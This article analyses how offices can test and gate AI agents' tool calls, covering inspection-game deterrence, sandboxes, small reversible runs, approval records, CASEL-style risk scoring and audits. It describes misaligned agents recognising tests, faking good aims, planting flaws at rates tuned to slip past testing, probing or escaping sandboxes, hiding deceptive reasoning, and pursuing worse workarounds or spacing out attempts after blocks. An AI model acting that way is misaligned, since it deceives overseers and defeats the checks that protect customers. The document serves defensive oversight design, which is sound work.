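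Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. A unit of education costs 1 for the less productive applicants and 0.5 for the more productive ones. The more productive applicants will study if 2 − *y*/2 is greater than 1, and the less productive ones will not if 2 − *y* is less than 1. Both conditions hold when *y* is between 1 and 2. This is a separating outcome, because the employer can tell the two groups apart by their choices. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing, which is a pooling outcome. A difference in cost makes separation possible but doesn't guarantee it. *Signalling*, a textbook chapter, describes a similar game that also has a pooling outcome in which nobody studies.

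An office agent that behaves well on a copy of the database is then allowed to work on the live one. Suppose an agent with bad aims values the harm it could do there at 1 and loses *c* by behaving well on the copy. It will imitate a well-meaning agent whenever *c* is less than 1. If it recognises the copy, *c* is close to zero, because damaging the copy would gain it nothing, so both agents pass. If it can't tell the copy from the live database, behaving well may mean giving up a real opportunity to do harm, which raises *c*.

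*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) starts from the observation that an agent can hide an ability but can't fake one it lacks. An agent that merges duplicate accounts correctly has shown that it can, but one that fails may be unable or unwilling. Good aims can be faked, because any agent able to do a harmless clean-up can do one in a trial, whatever its aims.

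In one model, a designer tests an agent and then decides what to let it do. If more capable agents are also better aligned, a high score is evidence of good aims, and the designer does as well as someone who knew the agent's aims and abilities. If more capable agents are worse aligned, testing is futile because they can pretend to be weaker agents, which the designer would trust more, so the best policy is to give every agent the same permissions. The model is highly simplified, but it shows that an office that expands an agent's permissions after each good score is assuming that skill and good aims go together.

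### Deterring harm with the chance of a test

Even if tests can't identify an agent with bad aims, the prospect of a test may stop it from doing harm. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes models in which an inspector with limited resources checks on someone who has an incentive to break the rules. Researchers have applied these models to arms control, tax audits and fare evasion.

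Suppose an agent gains *G* from doing real harm, loses *P* if a test catches it, and gets zero from behaving well. It thinks that its current run is a test with probability *t*. Harm then gains it (1 − *t*) × *G* and loses it *t* × *P* on average, so it refrains when

*t* > *G* / (*G* + *P*).

If *G* is 1 and *P* is 4, the threshold is 20%. If a test exposes only 80% of harmful actions, the threshold rises to about 24%. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) instead uses *G* / *P*, which would be 25% here, because offenders in its model keep their gains even when caught. An agent that damages a copy gains nothing.

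If the office tries every clean-up once on a copy before the live run, at least half of the agent's runs are tests. That is well above 20%, so an agent that can't tell tests from live runs should behave well in both. Its good behaviour then reveals little about its aims, but the customer records are safe for as long as the incentives hold.

Testing has to continue even when it finds nothing. An inspector who sees only good behaviour is tempted to save money by inspecting less, and the other side can then gain by breaking the rules again. If neither side can commit to a plan, usually the inspector checks some of the time and the other side breaks the rules some of the time. Von Stengel extends earlier work by Michael Maschler, who found that an inspector can do better by announcing a random inspection rate and committing to it. The other side then obeys the rules as long as inspections remain.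 The office could have a program choose the tests at random, at a rate that nobody lowers after a month in which the tests find nothing.

Commitment also determines whether a larger penalty helps. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) discusses the "paradox of penalties", in which a larger penalty without commitment reduces inspections but not misbehaviour. In laboratory experiments, higher penalties did reduce inspections, but offenders responded to them more than the theory predicts. With a committed inspector, a larger penalty lowers the testing rate needed for deterrence. If *P* were 10 instead of 4, that rate would fall from 20% to about 9%.

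Tests can have some effect even if the only penalty for failing is that the agent isn't used. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that runs 1,000 tests on a programming agent. If no test catches the agent planting a security flaw, the company uses the agent for 10,000 tasks. Before the tests, there is a 50% chance that the agent is misaligned.

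| How a misaligned agent behaves | Chance that it passes | Chance that an agent that passes is misaligned | Flaws planted in 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants flaws in 1% of tasks, whatever the setting | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
| Recognises every test and plants flaws only in real tasks | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |
| Can't tell tests from real tasks and chooses the rate that gains it most | 37% | 27% | 10 |

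In the last case, the agent plants flaws in about one task in 1,000. A higher rate would make it too likely to fail the tests, and a lower one would mean planting too few flaws if it passed. The tests therefore have a good chance of catching the agent, and they limit how often it plants flaws if they miss it, though a pass is much weaker evidence than in the first row.

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) shows that both effects depend on the agent being unsure whether its current run is real. If the agent remembers earlier runs, a random number of tests can create this uncertainty, but in the paper's model the tests are useless unless the operator commits to the plan in advance. If the agent remembers nothing between runs, tests can screen out bad aims even without commitment. The office should therefore start trials and live runs from the same saved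 state, with no memory of earlier trials.

### Weak points in the deterrence argument

Deterrence fails if the agent recognises too many tests. Suppose half of all runs are tests, the agent never mistakes a real run for a test, and it is deterred only if at least 20% of the runs it doesn't recognise as tests are tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, only about 9% of the remaining runs are tests, so the risk of being caught is too small to deter it. Under these assumptions, deterrence fails once the agent recognises more than 75% of tests.

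Small clues can add up over a long run. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) models an evaluation as a series of observations, each of which may help the agent tell whether it is in a test. Suppose each reply the agent receives is 1.2 times as probable in a test as in real work, independently of the others. After 20 replies, the odds that the agent is in a test have risen 38-fold.

If some clues appear only in real use, a misaligned agent can behave well until it sees one, and more tests of the same kind may not help. Chen and colleagues prove that enough tests will catch almost every misaligned agent if every clue the agent might see in real use has some minimum chance of appearing in a test. This holds even if the clues are otherwise quite informative. Realistic features should therefore appear in at least some trials, even if the office can't make every trial realistic.

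Another assumption is that the agent's goals stay the same between the trial and the real run. Bergemann and colleagues note that an agent's apparent preferences usually depend on its instructions. A new prompt, a model update or text planted by an attacker could therefore change those preferences. Deterrence also does not prevent honest mistakes, which may account for most of the 2% risk.

The office might penalise an agent by ending the session or withdrawing its permissions, but this deters the agent only if it takes the penalty into account when choosing what to do. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, tested penalties in a simulated town where agents running a Grok model could steal, fight and set fires. In one study, punished agents typically committed another crime within one hour of game time, and a single agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions. When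 the rules instead blocked crimes before they took effect, no crimes occurred.

That agent's prompt had pushed it towards crime, so the result may not apply to an ordinary office agent. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also designed the system that refused the crimes. Still, a block works whether or not an agent responds to penalties.

A stated penalty can make behaviour worse. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, asked twelve models to choose a supplier for a company. A regulation required a certified supplier, but the cheapest certified supplier cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. When the prompt mentioned no fine, ten of the models always complied. When it added that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell in seven of the twelve. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%, while five models still complied every time.

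The drop partly fits the theory, because an unlikely $2,400 fine costs less on average than a certain $2,400 saving is worth. The models may have assumed a larger penalty when the prompt mentioned none. They may also have treated the rule as absolute until the fine made breaking it seem like something they could pay for. Either way, telling an agent that the office tests 5% of runs could be worse than just forbidding it to delete active accounts. The office can set a high testing rate in its own software, state the prohibition plainly, and tell the agent only that some runs are tests.

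### Remedies from malware analysis

Security analysts run suspicious programs in sandboxes, and malware writers have long designed their programs to behave harmlessly when they detect a sandbox. In *Evasive Intelligence*, Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues (2026) use this history to recommend ways of testing AI agents. They compare agents to malware only in that both can react to the conditions of a test. The paper reports no experiments, so the figures below come from the running example.

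One recommendation is to repeat a task in several different environments and report the worst result. The office might vary how the tools are set up, how quickly they respond and what they log. Suppose *d* is 0.5, recognition and false alarms are independent between runs, and the gate blocks the clean-up if any run raises a flag. Three runs lower the expected loss from $13.98 to $11.80, but a fourth raises it to $12.64 because of its cost and the extra false alarms. If all the environments share a clue that reveals they are sandboxes, the agent recognises either all of them or none. The expected loss with three runs is then $17.80, so repetition is worthwhile only if the environments don't share such a clue.

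Aonzo and colleagues also recommend "shadow executions", in which the agent uses tools that closely resemble the real ones but the system withholds irreversible effects. The office could let the agent read current customer records while holding back its deletions and emails. If this lowered *d* from 0.5 to 0.2, it would save $4.80 per clean-up, so the office could justify paying up to $4.80 more for a shadow execution than for an ordinary sandboxed run.

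The illusion is hard to maintain over many steps. After the agent deletes an account, its next query should show that the account is gone, and so should every other connected system. Nobody will reply to an email that the system never sent. The agent also handles real customer data during the trial, and if the system failed to withhold an action, the effects would be real. Anthropic's exercises with an accidental internet connection illustrate this danger. The office should give the agent credentials that can't carry out the irreversible step, instead of relying on one program to intercept it.

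A third measure is to treat repeated attempts to investigate the test environment as a warning sign. Anthropic now uses a classifier to detect aggressive probing or escape attempts during its cybersecurity tests, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

In ordinary office work, some checking is desirable, such as confirming which database the agent is connected to before it deletes anything. The PocketOS agent would have done less damage if it had done this. Suppose one agent in 1,000 has conflicting aims, and half of those agents probe their environment repeatedly, as do 5% of other agents. An agent that probes repeatedly has only about a 1% chance of having conflicting aims. Repeated probing therefore justifies a closer look and narrower permissions, but not a conclusion about the agent's intent.

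Training an agent not to probe could also teach it to hide its probing. Kovařík and colleagues cite an OpenAI model that was penalised for showing signs of deceptive reasoning and learned to conceal them while continuing the bad behaviour. Anthropic modified its classifier for use in training so that models would have less incentive to evade it.

Finally, Aonzo and colleagues recommend repeating tests at unpredictable times after deployment. This can reveal changes caused by a new model version or tool, and it maintains the chance of being tested, which deterrence depends on. This work continues for as long as the agent is in use. Neither malware analysts nor malware writers have won their contest, because sandboxes and the methods for detecting them have improved together. The office should therefore expect its estimate of *d* to go out of date.

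### Small real executions that can be undone

The office can test the agent on a small piece of real work instead of trying to imitate reality. The agent could delete ten accounts, with soft deletion switched on, rather than tidy the whole database. The office would then check the result and restore any account that the agent should have kept. Unlike a trial on a copy, this run includes the clues found in real work, which the test needs, given Chen and colleagues' result.

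A small batch can easily miss a rare mistake. If the agent would wrongly delete 21 of 212 accounts, a random batch of ten has a 66% chance of including at least one of them. If it would wrongly delete only three, the chance is 14%. The batch would need 88 accounts to have an 80% chance of including at least one of the three.

Suppose checking the batch costs $1, a harmful batch costs $50 to put right, and the false-alarm rate is still 5%. If harmful clean-ups typically affect 21 accounts, testing a batch before deciding on the rest loses about $9.52 on average, which is less than a sandboxed run with *d* at 0.5. If they typically affect only three accounts, the batch test loses about $19.40, which is barely better than blocking. The office might use both methods for an important clean-up, because a full run on a copy is better at finding rare mistakes and a small real run is better at showing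 how the agent behaves when its actions count.

The office should choose the accounts at random, because the agent might start with the easy cases if it chose them itself. Even with a random sample, the agent could infer from the size of the job that it is a trial. An agent with conflicting aims could behave well with ten accounts and misbehave once it has permission to delete thousands. The office can reduce this risk by doing all its clean-ups in small batches and checking some of them, so that the agent never has the chance to delete many accounts at once.

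This method works only when the office can reverse the action or tolerate the harm. The office can easily restore ten deleted accounts, but one email can disclose the entire customer list. A $1 payment to a new supplier limits the loss, but it is a useful test only if someone phones the supplier to ask whether the money arrived.

### Honesty about what is real

Realistic tests may require the operator to deceive the agent about what is real, and some people will object to this on principle. In practice, an agent that is often deceived about its surroundings also has less reason to believe a true warning that a database is live. False statements can also make an agent doubt what is real. Anthropic believes that incorrectly telling its models they had no internet access may have had this effect in its cybersecurity exercises.

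Anthropic now asks its testing partners to state limits as instructions instead of claims about the environment. For example, they should tell a model not to access the internet, rather than that it has no access. The instruction still applies if the network is misconfigured. The office could likewise write "treat every customer record as live", which is reasonable in both a trial and a real run.

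The office can keep its agent unsure whether it is being tested without lying to it. In Chen and colleagues' model, the agent knows that some runs are tests and knows the rules for choosing them, but not which kind of run it is in. The office could tell its agent the same thing. An agent that knows about the tests may mistake a live database for one and become careless, so the disclosure should come with the instruction to treat every record as live.

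*Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses "honest tests", in which an agent has credible evidence that harmful or dishonest behaviour really will earn a reward, and the operator sees whether it takes the reward. This can expose an agent that wants immediate rewards, but a refusal is weak evidence of good aims, because an agent that is hiding its aims until later has a reason to refuse.

Shadow executions raise the same issue when a tool falsely reports that it has deleted an account. The office can avoid the false report by queuing every proposed deletion, in trials and real runs alike, and having the tool return "queued for approval". This message is true in both settings and doesn't reveal which one the agent is in. However, queuing delays every real deletion and suits only tasks that can continue before the deletion takes effect.

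## Putting the rule into a running system and checking it

A gate has to apply the whole rule to every call, so the order of the steps matters. Cheap checks should settle most calls before any expensive test begins. For each proposed call, the office's gate would do the following:

1. Check the call against the fixed prohibitions and block it if it breaks one.
2. List the call's effects and decide whether it is reversible, compensable or irreversible. The effect that is hardest to undo determines the class.
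3. Estimate *p* from the record of similar requests or from a calibrated score.
4. Estimate *B*, and estimate *L* after any recovery.
5. Calculate the expected loss from allowing the call, blocking it, and running each available test.
6. If a test has the lowest expected loss, run it.
7. Update *p* with the result.
8. Allow the call if the updated *p* is below *B* / (*B* + *L*). Otherwise, block it or refer it to a person.
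9. Record the decision, the figures behind it and, later, the outcome.

The table shows these steps applied to three actions, with illustrative figures. In each case, a mistaken block costs $20, and sandboxing costs $1 per run and flags 5% of harmless actions.

| Step | Email to a known customer | $3,000 wire to a new supplier | Clean-up script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prohibitions | Passes: no attachment | Passes: below the payment limit | Passes: leaves backups alone |
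| Class | Compensable | Irreversible | Reversible while backups last |
| *p* | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| *L* | $56 | $3,000 | $487 |
| Loss if allowed | $2.80 | $60.00 | $9.74 |
| Loss if blocked | $19.00 | $19.60 | $19.60 |
| Loss if sandboxed (detection rate) | $3.35 (50%) | $49.98 (20%) | $3.93 (80%) |
| Loss with another test | $5.00: the manager reads it | $7.00: hold it and phone the supplier | $5.00: the manager checks it |
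| Test chosen | None | Phone call | Sandboxed run |
| *p* after a good result | 5% (no test) | 0.20% | 0.43% |
| Break-even *p* | 26% | 0.66% | 3.9% |
| Decision | Send | Pay | Run |
| Record | Message and recipient | Account number and who confirmed it | Exact script, time of the copy, backup location |

The email is the most likely of the three to be harmful, but the agent sends it untested because an apology would repair most of the damage. If the office noticed none of the mistakes that a sandboxed run misses, sandboxing the clean-up would lose $5.98, and it would be better to ask the manager, which costs $5.

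The office can do much of this work in advance by calculating, for each kind of action, the range of *p* in which a test is worthwhile. The gate then only has to estimate *p* and look up the response. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends planning recovery for each class of action before deployment, and judging an undo by its consequences. For example, restoring a file doesn't withdraw a release that has gone out.

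### Prohibitions and records

Prohibitions come first because they apply whatever *p* is. In Claude Code, nobody can override an administrator's deny rule from within a session. Anthropic explains that the classifier also has its own hard and soft rules. A user can lift a soft block by describing the exact action, but a general request such as "clean up the repo" isn't enough.

A limit the user only mentions in conversation is less secure. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the classifier rereads such limits from the session each time, so a limit can disappear if compaction removes the message. Summer Yue's agent apparently lost its instruction this way.

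Rules that match the text of a command can also fail. In Claude Code, a rule requiring approval for commands that begin with "git push" misses the same command with an option between "git" and "push". Credentials that can't delete the backups are therefore safer than a list of forbidden commands.

The record should tie each approval to one exact call and to the information behind it. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a payment whose amount changes to $7,200 after approval. The change cancels the approval, so the system has to decide again. In *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a user's confirmation similarly covers one exact proposal, applies to the current state of the data, and works only once.

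Their system also records a call before running it, so that the agent can't repeat a one-time operation while its outcome is unknown. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) lists "unknown after a crash" as a separate way for a call to end, in which case the agent must check what happened before trying again. If the office's system crashed during the wire transfer, an agent that assumed the transfer had failed could pay the supplier twice.

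### How CASEL chooses a response

CASEL, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, automates a similar procedure. It takes five inputs for each call: the probability that the call is wrong, the consequence if it is, the reversibility class, the ambiguity of the request, and the age of the evidence. CASEL scores the consequence from 0 to 1 by multiplying a fixed severity for the tool by a factor for the size of the action, such as the amount of money or number of records.

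If the request is too ambiguous, CASEL asks the user to clarify it. If the evidence is too old and the agent can refresh it, CASEL has it checked again. Otherwise, the reversibility class determines which responses are available. CASEL can always run or verify a call. It can sandbox reversible changes and some tools with a dry run, and it can request approval for compensable and irreversible actions. For each available response it then calculates

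share of risk remaining × probability × consequence + computing cost + interruption cost

and chooses the lowest total. An operator can also set a limit on probability times consequence, above which no call runs directly.

In the simulation, 100% of the risk remains if the call runs directly, 42% after verification, 15% after a sandboxed run and 4% after human approval. The table applies the paper's default costs to three calls, each with a 20% chance of error. The consequence scores are illustrative.

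| Call | Consequence | Run directly | Verify | Sandbox | Ask for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.05 | **0.01** | 0.02 | Unavailable | Unavailable |
| Reversible edit | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.05 | **0.04** | Unavailable |
| Irreversible transfer | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.09 | Unavailable | **0.06** |

The share of risk remaining after a sandboxed run corresponds to 1 − *s* in the office's formula. CASEL has no equivalent of *f*, the false-alarm rate. A sandbox that wrongly stopped half of all harmless edits would get the same score as one that stopped none, so an operator who adopts the rule should add a penalty for false alarms.

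CASEL never sandboxes an irreversible commitment. This makes sense for payments and emails, because a sandbox can't reproduce their recipients and the assumed 15% would be far too low. The rule is less suitable for deletions. The clean-up script can't be undone without a backup, but running it on a copy would expose most of the harm. The gate should therefore check separately whether a sandbox can reveal the harm and whether anyone can undo it.

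### What the simulation found

Zhang and colleagues tested CASEL in a simulation with 20 random seeds. Each seed had 120,000 test actions, divided into runs of 20. Of these actions, 58% only read data, 28% were reversible changes and 14% were irreversible. A run counted as seriously harmful if at least one failed action had a consequence of 0.45 or more. The last five rules in the table used the same amount of computing.

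| Rule | Runs with serious harm | Actions sent for approval | Runs with no failed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run everything directly | 32.76% | 0% | 29.48% |
| Verify everything | 15.47% | 0% | 58.81% |
| Rank by probability of error | 14.75% | 6.9% | 48.79% |
| Rank by consequence | 4.38% | 13.8% | 43.54% |
| Rank by probability × consequence | 5.82% | 12.6% | 46.26% |
| CASEL | 7.02% | 8.7% | 47.01% |
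| CASEL limited to verification | 15.53% | 0% | 46.56% |

CASEL halved serious harm compared with a rule based only on the probability of error. The simpler rule that multiplied probability by consequence reduced serious harm slightly more, but it sent about 45% more actions to a person than CASEL did. For every 1,000 runs, it required about 780 more approvals and resulted in 12 fewer runs with serious harm. If each approval cost $5, preventing one such run would cost about $325. An office that would lose $1,000 from each such run might prefer the simpler rule, although average harm was almost the same under both.

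These results assume that a sandboxed run removes 85% of the risk and that approval removes 96%, but nobody has measured either figure. When the researchers halved the effectiveness of every response, serious harm under CASEL rose to 21.0%. That was still lower than the 24.3% under the rule based only on probability, so the ranking of the two rules is more reliable than the harm rates.

The comparison in the last row also depends on these assumptions. The researchers made CASEL ignore reversibility by limiting it to verification, which removed its two strongest responses. Even verifying every action left serious harm at 15.47%, so the limited version's 15.53% was close to the best it could do. The result shows the value of having stronger responses, but it doesn't isolate the value of classifying actions correctly.

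In a separate test, the request lacked essential information for 10% of actions. Asking clarifying questions cut serious harm from 19.1% to 8.4%, though the simulation assumed that a question removed 95% of errors caused by missing information. For a request as vague as "tidy up the customer database", asking a question may still be the best first response.

### Harm that builds up over a run

A gate that checks each call separately can miss harm that builds up over several steps. If it refuses only scripts that delete more than 50 accounts, an agent could still delete 212 accounts by running five smaller scripts. The gate should therefore count deletions over the whole session, and perhaps over the whole day.

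One way to handle such sequences is to keep a short list of facts about the session. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) built a small file system in which harm always took more than one step, such as deleting a file and later sending a message. Their gate tracked whether the agent was in a protected folder, had write access, had confirmation, and had already issued a destructive command.

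Baheri and Wei's gate works backwards from the end of a task to calculate the highest chance of eventual harm from each combination of facts. It then keeps forbidding actions until the highest chance from the starting point is within a set limit. Because the logs used to build the gate contained no harmful sequences, a simpler method assigned those sequences zero probability, and it failed every time an adversary tested it. The gate instead uses worst-case assumptions for actions missing from the logs.

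With this gate, seven agents caused no harm in 1,050 episodes. Without it, one of them, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, caused harm in 20.7% of its episodes. The gate also works if the office changes models, because its calculation covers anything an agent could do within the permitted actions. But the test system had only six kinds of action, and the researchers knew which facts mattered, while an office could easily leave out a fact that matters.

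They also tested whether the facts were sufficient. If the facts are sufficient, knowing the previous state should not help predict what an action does in the current one. When they removed the fact about confirmation, 4 of the 7 combinations they could test failed. A failed test shows that something is missing, but a pass doesn't prove that the list is complete.

A model can also watch the session for growing danger. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,139 simulated runs, each marked with the first warning sign and the point at which harm became irreversible. The best of 16 models, GPT-4o, stopped the run between those points and correctly identified the danger 40.74% of the time. Late stops were rare, but on average the models stopped 47% of runs before any warning sign. Newer models may do better, but an office using such a monitor should check for needless interruptions.

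### Dependence and risk budgets

Errors in a run often have a common cause, such as a misunderstood instruction. Suppose an agent runs 20 clean-up scripts, each of which ran cleanly in the sandbox but still has a 0.43% chance of causing a $1,000 loss. The expected loss is about $86 whether or not the errors are related. If they are independent, the chance that at least one script does harm is 8.2%. If one misunderstanding affects all 20, the office has a 0.43% chance of losing $20,000. Once the office finds one bad script, it should raise *p* for the rest of the session.

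Giving each run CASEL's optional risk budget raised the share of runs with serious harm from 7.02% to 11.82% with the same amount of computing. The budget limits the sum of probability times consequence over all actions that run directly. Any action that would push the total over the limit needs a check, however small its own risk.

When the budget ran out late in a run, CASEL had to check actions that were unlikely to do much harm, which left less computing for dangerous ones. But the budget also cut human approvals from 8.7% of actions to 4.3%, so it partly replaced human attention with computing. It depended on risk estimates never being too low, but they were too low for 54% of the actions that ran directly. It also did not count the risk that remained after a check, which accounted for about half of all the harm.

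Past risk should affect the next decision only if it changes that decision's *p* or *L*. For example, a message to an outsider could do more damage if the agent has just read the customer list. A daily limit on how many accounts an agent may delete differs from a risk budget because it directly limits the possible loss.

### After a block

A blocked agent may stop, ask for permission or try another route. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 720 actions that needed review at OpenAI. The reviewer denied seven of them. The agent then found a safer alternative in four cases and asked the user in the other three.

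Letting the agent try again after a block can help it complete more tasks. In Baheri and Wei's experiment, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters completed 3.3% of its tasks without the gate and 38.7% with it. The model kept trying to give itself write access too early, but after a block it went back for the confirmation it had skipped. The gate ended the task on the fourth refusal in a row.

The agent also needs the reason for a blocked call. When Sankar and colleagues told agents which rule they had broken and gave them a hint, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719 and successful corrections rose from 34 to 48, which was still few compared with the number of blocks. Four of the five models completed more tasks, but the largest completed fewer.

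An agent blocked by the gate may try another route that is worse. Anthropic describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public website. A denial should therefore cover the result the agent was seeking as well as the command. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes Codex's instructions for a blocked agent, which forbid workarounds to the same outcome and allow it to continue only if it has a much safer alternative.

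If each attempt at a harmful action had an independent 20% chance of passing the gate, an agent that tried three times would succeed 49% of the time. The gate therefore needs a rule for repeated blocks.

Claude Code's auto mode pauses when a session reaches three blocks in a row or 20 in total, and stays paused until the user approves a blocked action. Users can't change these thresholds. The limit of 20 stops an agent that avoids three blocks in a row by mixing in harmless actions. But if the classifier blocked 5% of harmless actions, ordinary work would also reach that limit after about 400 reviewed actions.

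Codex stops the agent's current turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. These limits are better suited to long sessions with occasional false alarms, but an agent that spaces out its attempts could stay just below them indefinitely.

Neither product treats repeated blocks as proof of bad intent. If false alarms were independent and affected 5% of harmless actions, three harmless actions in a row would all be blocked only once in 8,000 times. But Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. One such gap can cause many false alarms, so a person should look at what the agent was trying to do.

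During an unattended run, there may be nobody to ask. Anthropic originally ended such runs when they reached the limit. In the current version, the action is blocked but the agent keeps working. That avoids losing a night's work to false alarms, but it lets a misguided agent keep trying. For overnight work with customer records, the office should end the session itself and leave the case for the manager.

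### What to audit

The office should look for harmful actions that the gate allowed. Staff will learn of some only when a customer complains, so customers need a way to report mistakes, and each action needs an identifier that staff can trace. The office should also inspect a random sample of allowed actions, because complaints miss harm that nobody notices.

If the office inspects some groups more often than others, it has to adjust its count of missed harms. *PinSieve* (2026), which describes a system for checking the quality of a company's content, weights each inspected item by the inverse of its chance of inspection. Suppose the office inspects every large clean-up and a third of the small ones, and finds one missed harm in each group. The miss among the small clean-ups counts as three, so the estimated total is four. If the gate also blocked 16 harmful scripts, its estimated miss rate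 is 20% (4 of 20). Without the adjustment, it would be 11% (2 of 18).

The manager should also review blocked actions to see how many were harmless. The review should include delays, retries and cases where a person overrules the gate, because these show how much false alarms disrupt work. If one rule causes many false alarms, it is probably too broad.

After each clean sandboxed run, the office should compare the predicted effects with the real ones, such as the accounts deleted from the copy and from the live database. The sandbox should also start from the state the agent will face. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied a task that one agent began and another finished. Testing the second agent in a clean workspace predicted a harm rate of 17.8%, but the real rate was 11.5%. Starting the test from the first agent's saved workspace predicted about 11.8%.

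The log should show when harm occurred as well as whether it did. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a stricter gate would have stopped the run before the harm. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, the log could support a harm limit of 6.4% when it recorded harm at each step, but no lower than 15.9% when it didn't.

The office should rehearse recoveries on a schedule and after any change to the system, rather than rely on a tool's label. Waghmare and Sufi labelled a Git command for saving changes as restorable, but when they tested it, the documented undo failed to restore an unfinished merge.

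### What blocked actions would have done

Errors are hardest to find when the gate blocks an action, because no one sees what the action would have done. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of a bank that never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid their loans. If an agent's gate learns only from actions it allowed, it may never stop misclassifying some harmless action as dangerous, as *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) points out.

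One remedy is to give every action at least a small chance of running. This would be expensive for clean-up scripts. A flagged script has a 24.6% chance of being harmful, so running one on the live database would cost $246 on average, compared with $5 for the manager to examine it. Random exceptions make more sense for mildly risky emails. If the gate blocks an action without testing it, the office can run the action on a copy afterwards.

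A log also doesn't show what an agent would have done if a call had been refused. Zhao and colleagues had a log of 7,200 episodes in which every call ran, and wanted to predict the effect of two gates that would refuse risky calls and let the agent try again. They would accept a gate only if its harm rate was at most 25%. They couldn't tell from the log alone whether either gate met that limit, so they restored the saved state at each point where a gate would first have refused a call and let the agent continue from there.

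| Proposed gate | Harm rate possible from the log | Predicted from saved states | Measured in live tests | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24.4% to 34.5% | 27.9% | 28.8% | Reject |
| Second | 10.0% to 45.1% | 15.8% | 16.5% | Accept |

If they had assumed the agent would stop after a refusal, they would have estimated the first gate's harm rate at 24.45% and wrongly accepted the gate. The reruns took 15% of the agent calls needed to test both gates live. The office could do similar reruns by saving a copy of the system whenever the gate blocks a call.

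These predictions apply only if the agent stays the same and doesn't know about the new gate. When the researchers mentioned the gate in the agent's instructions, the agent abandoned tasks more often than predicted from the log. When they replaced the model, the new one reproduced none of 99 logged episodes. The office should therefore re-estimate *p* and the sandbox's detection rate after a model update.
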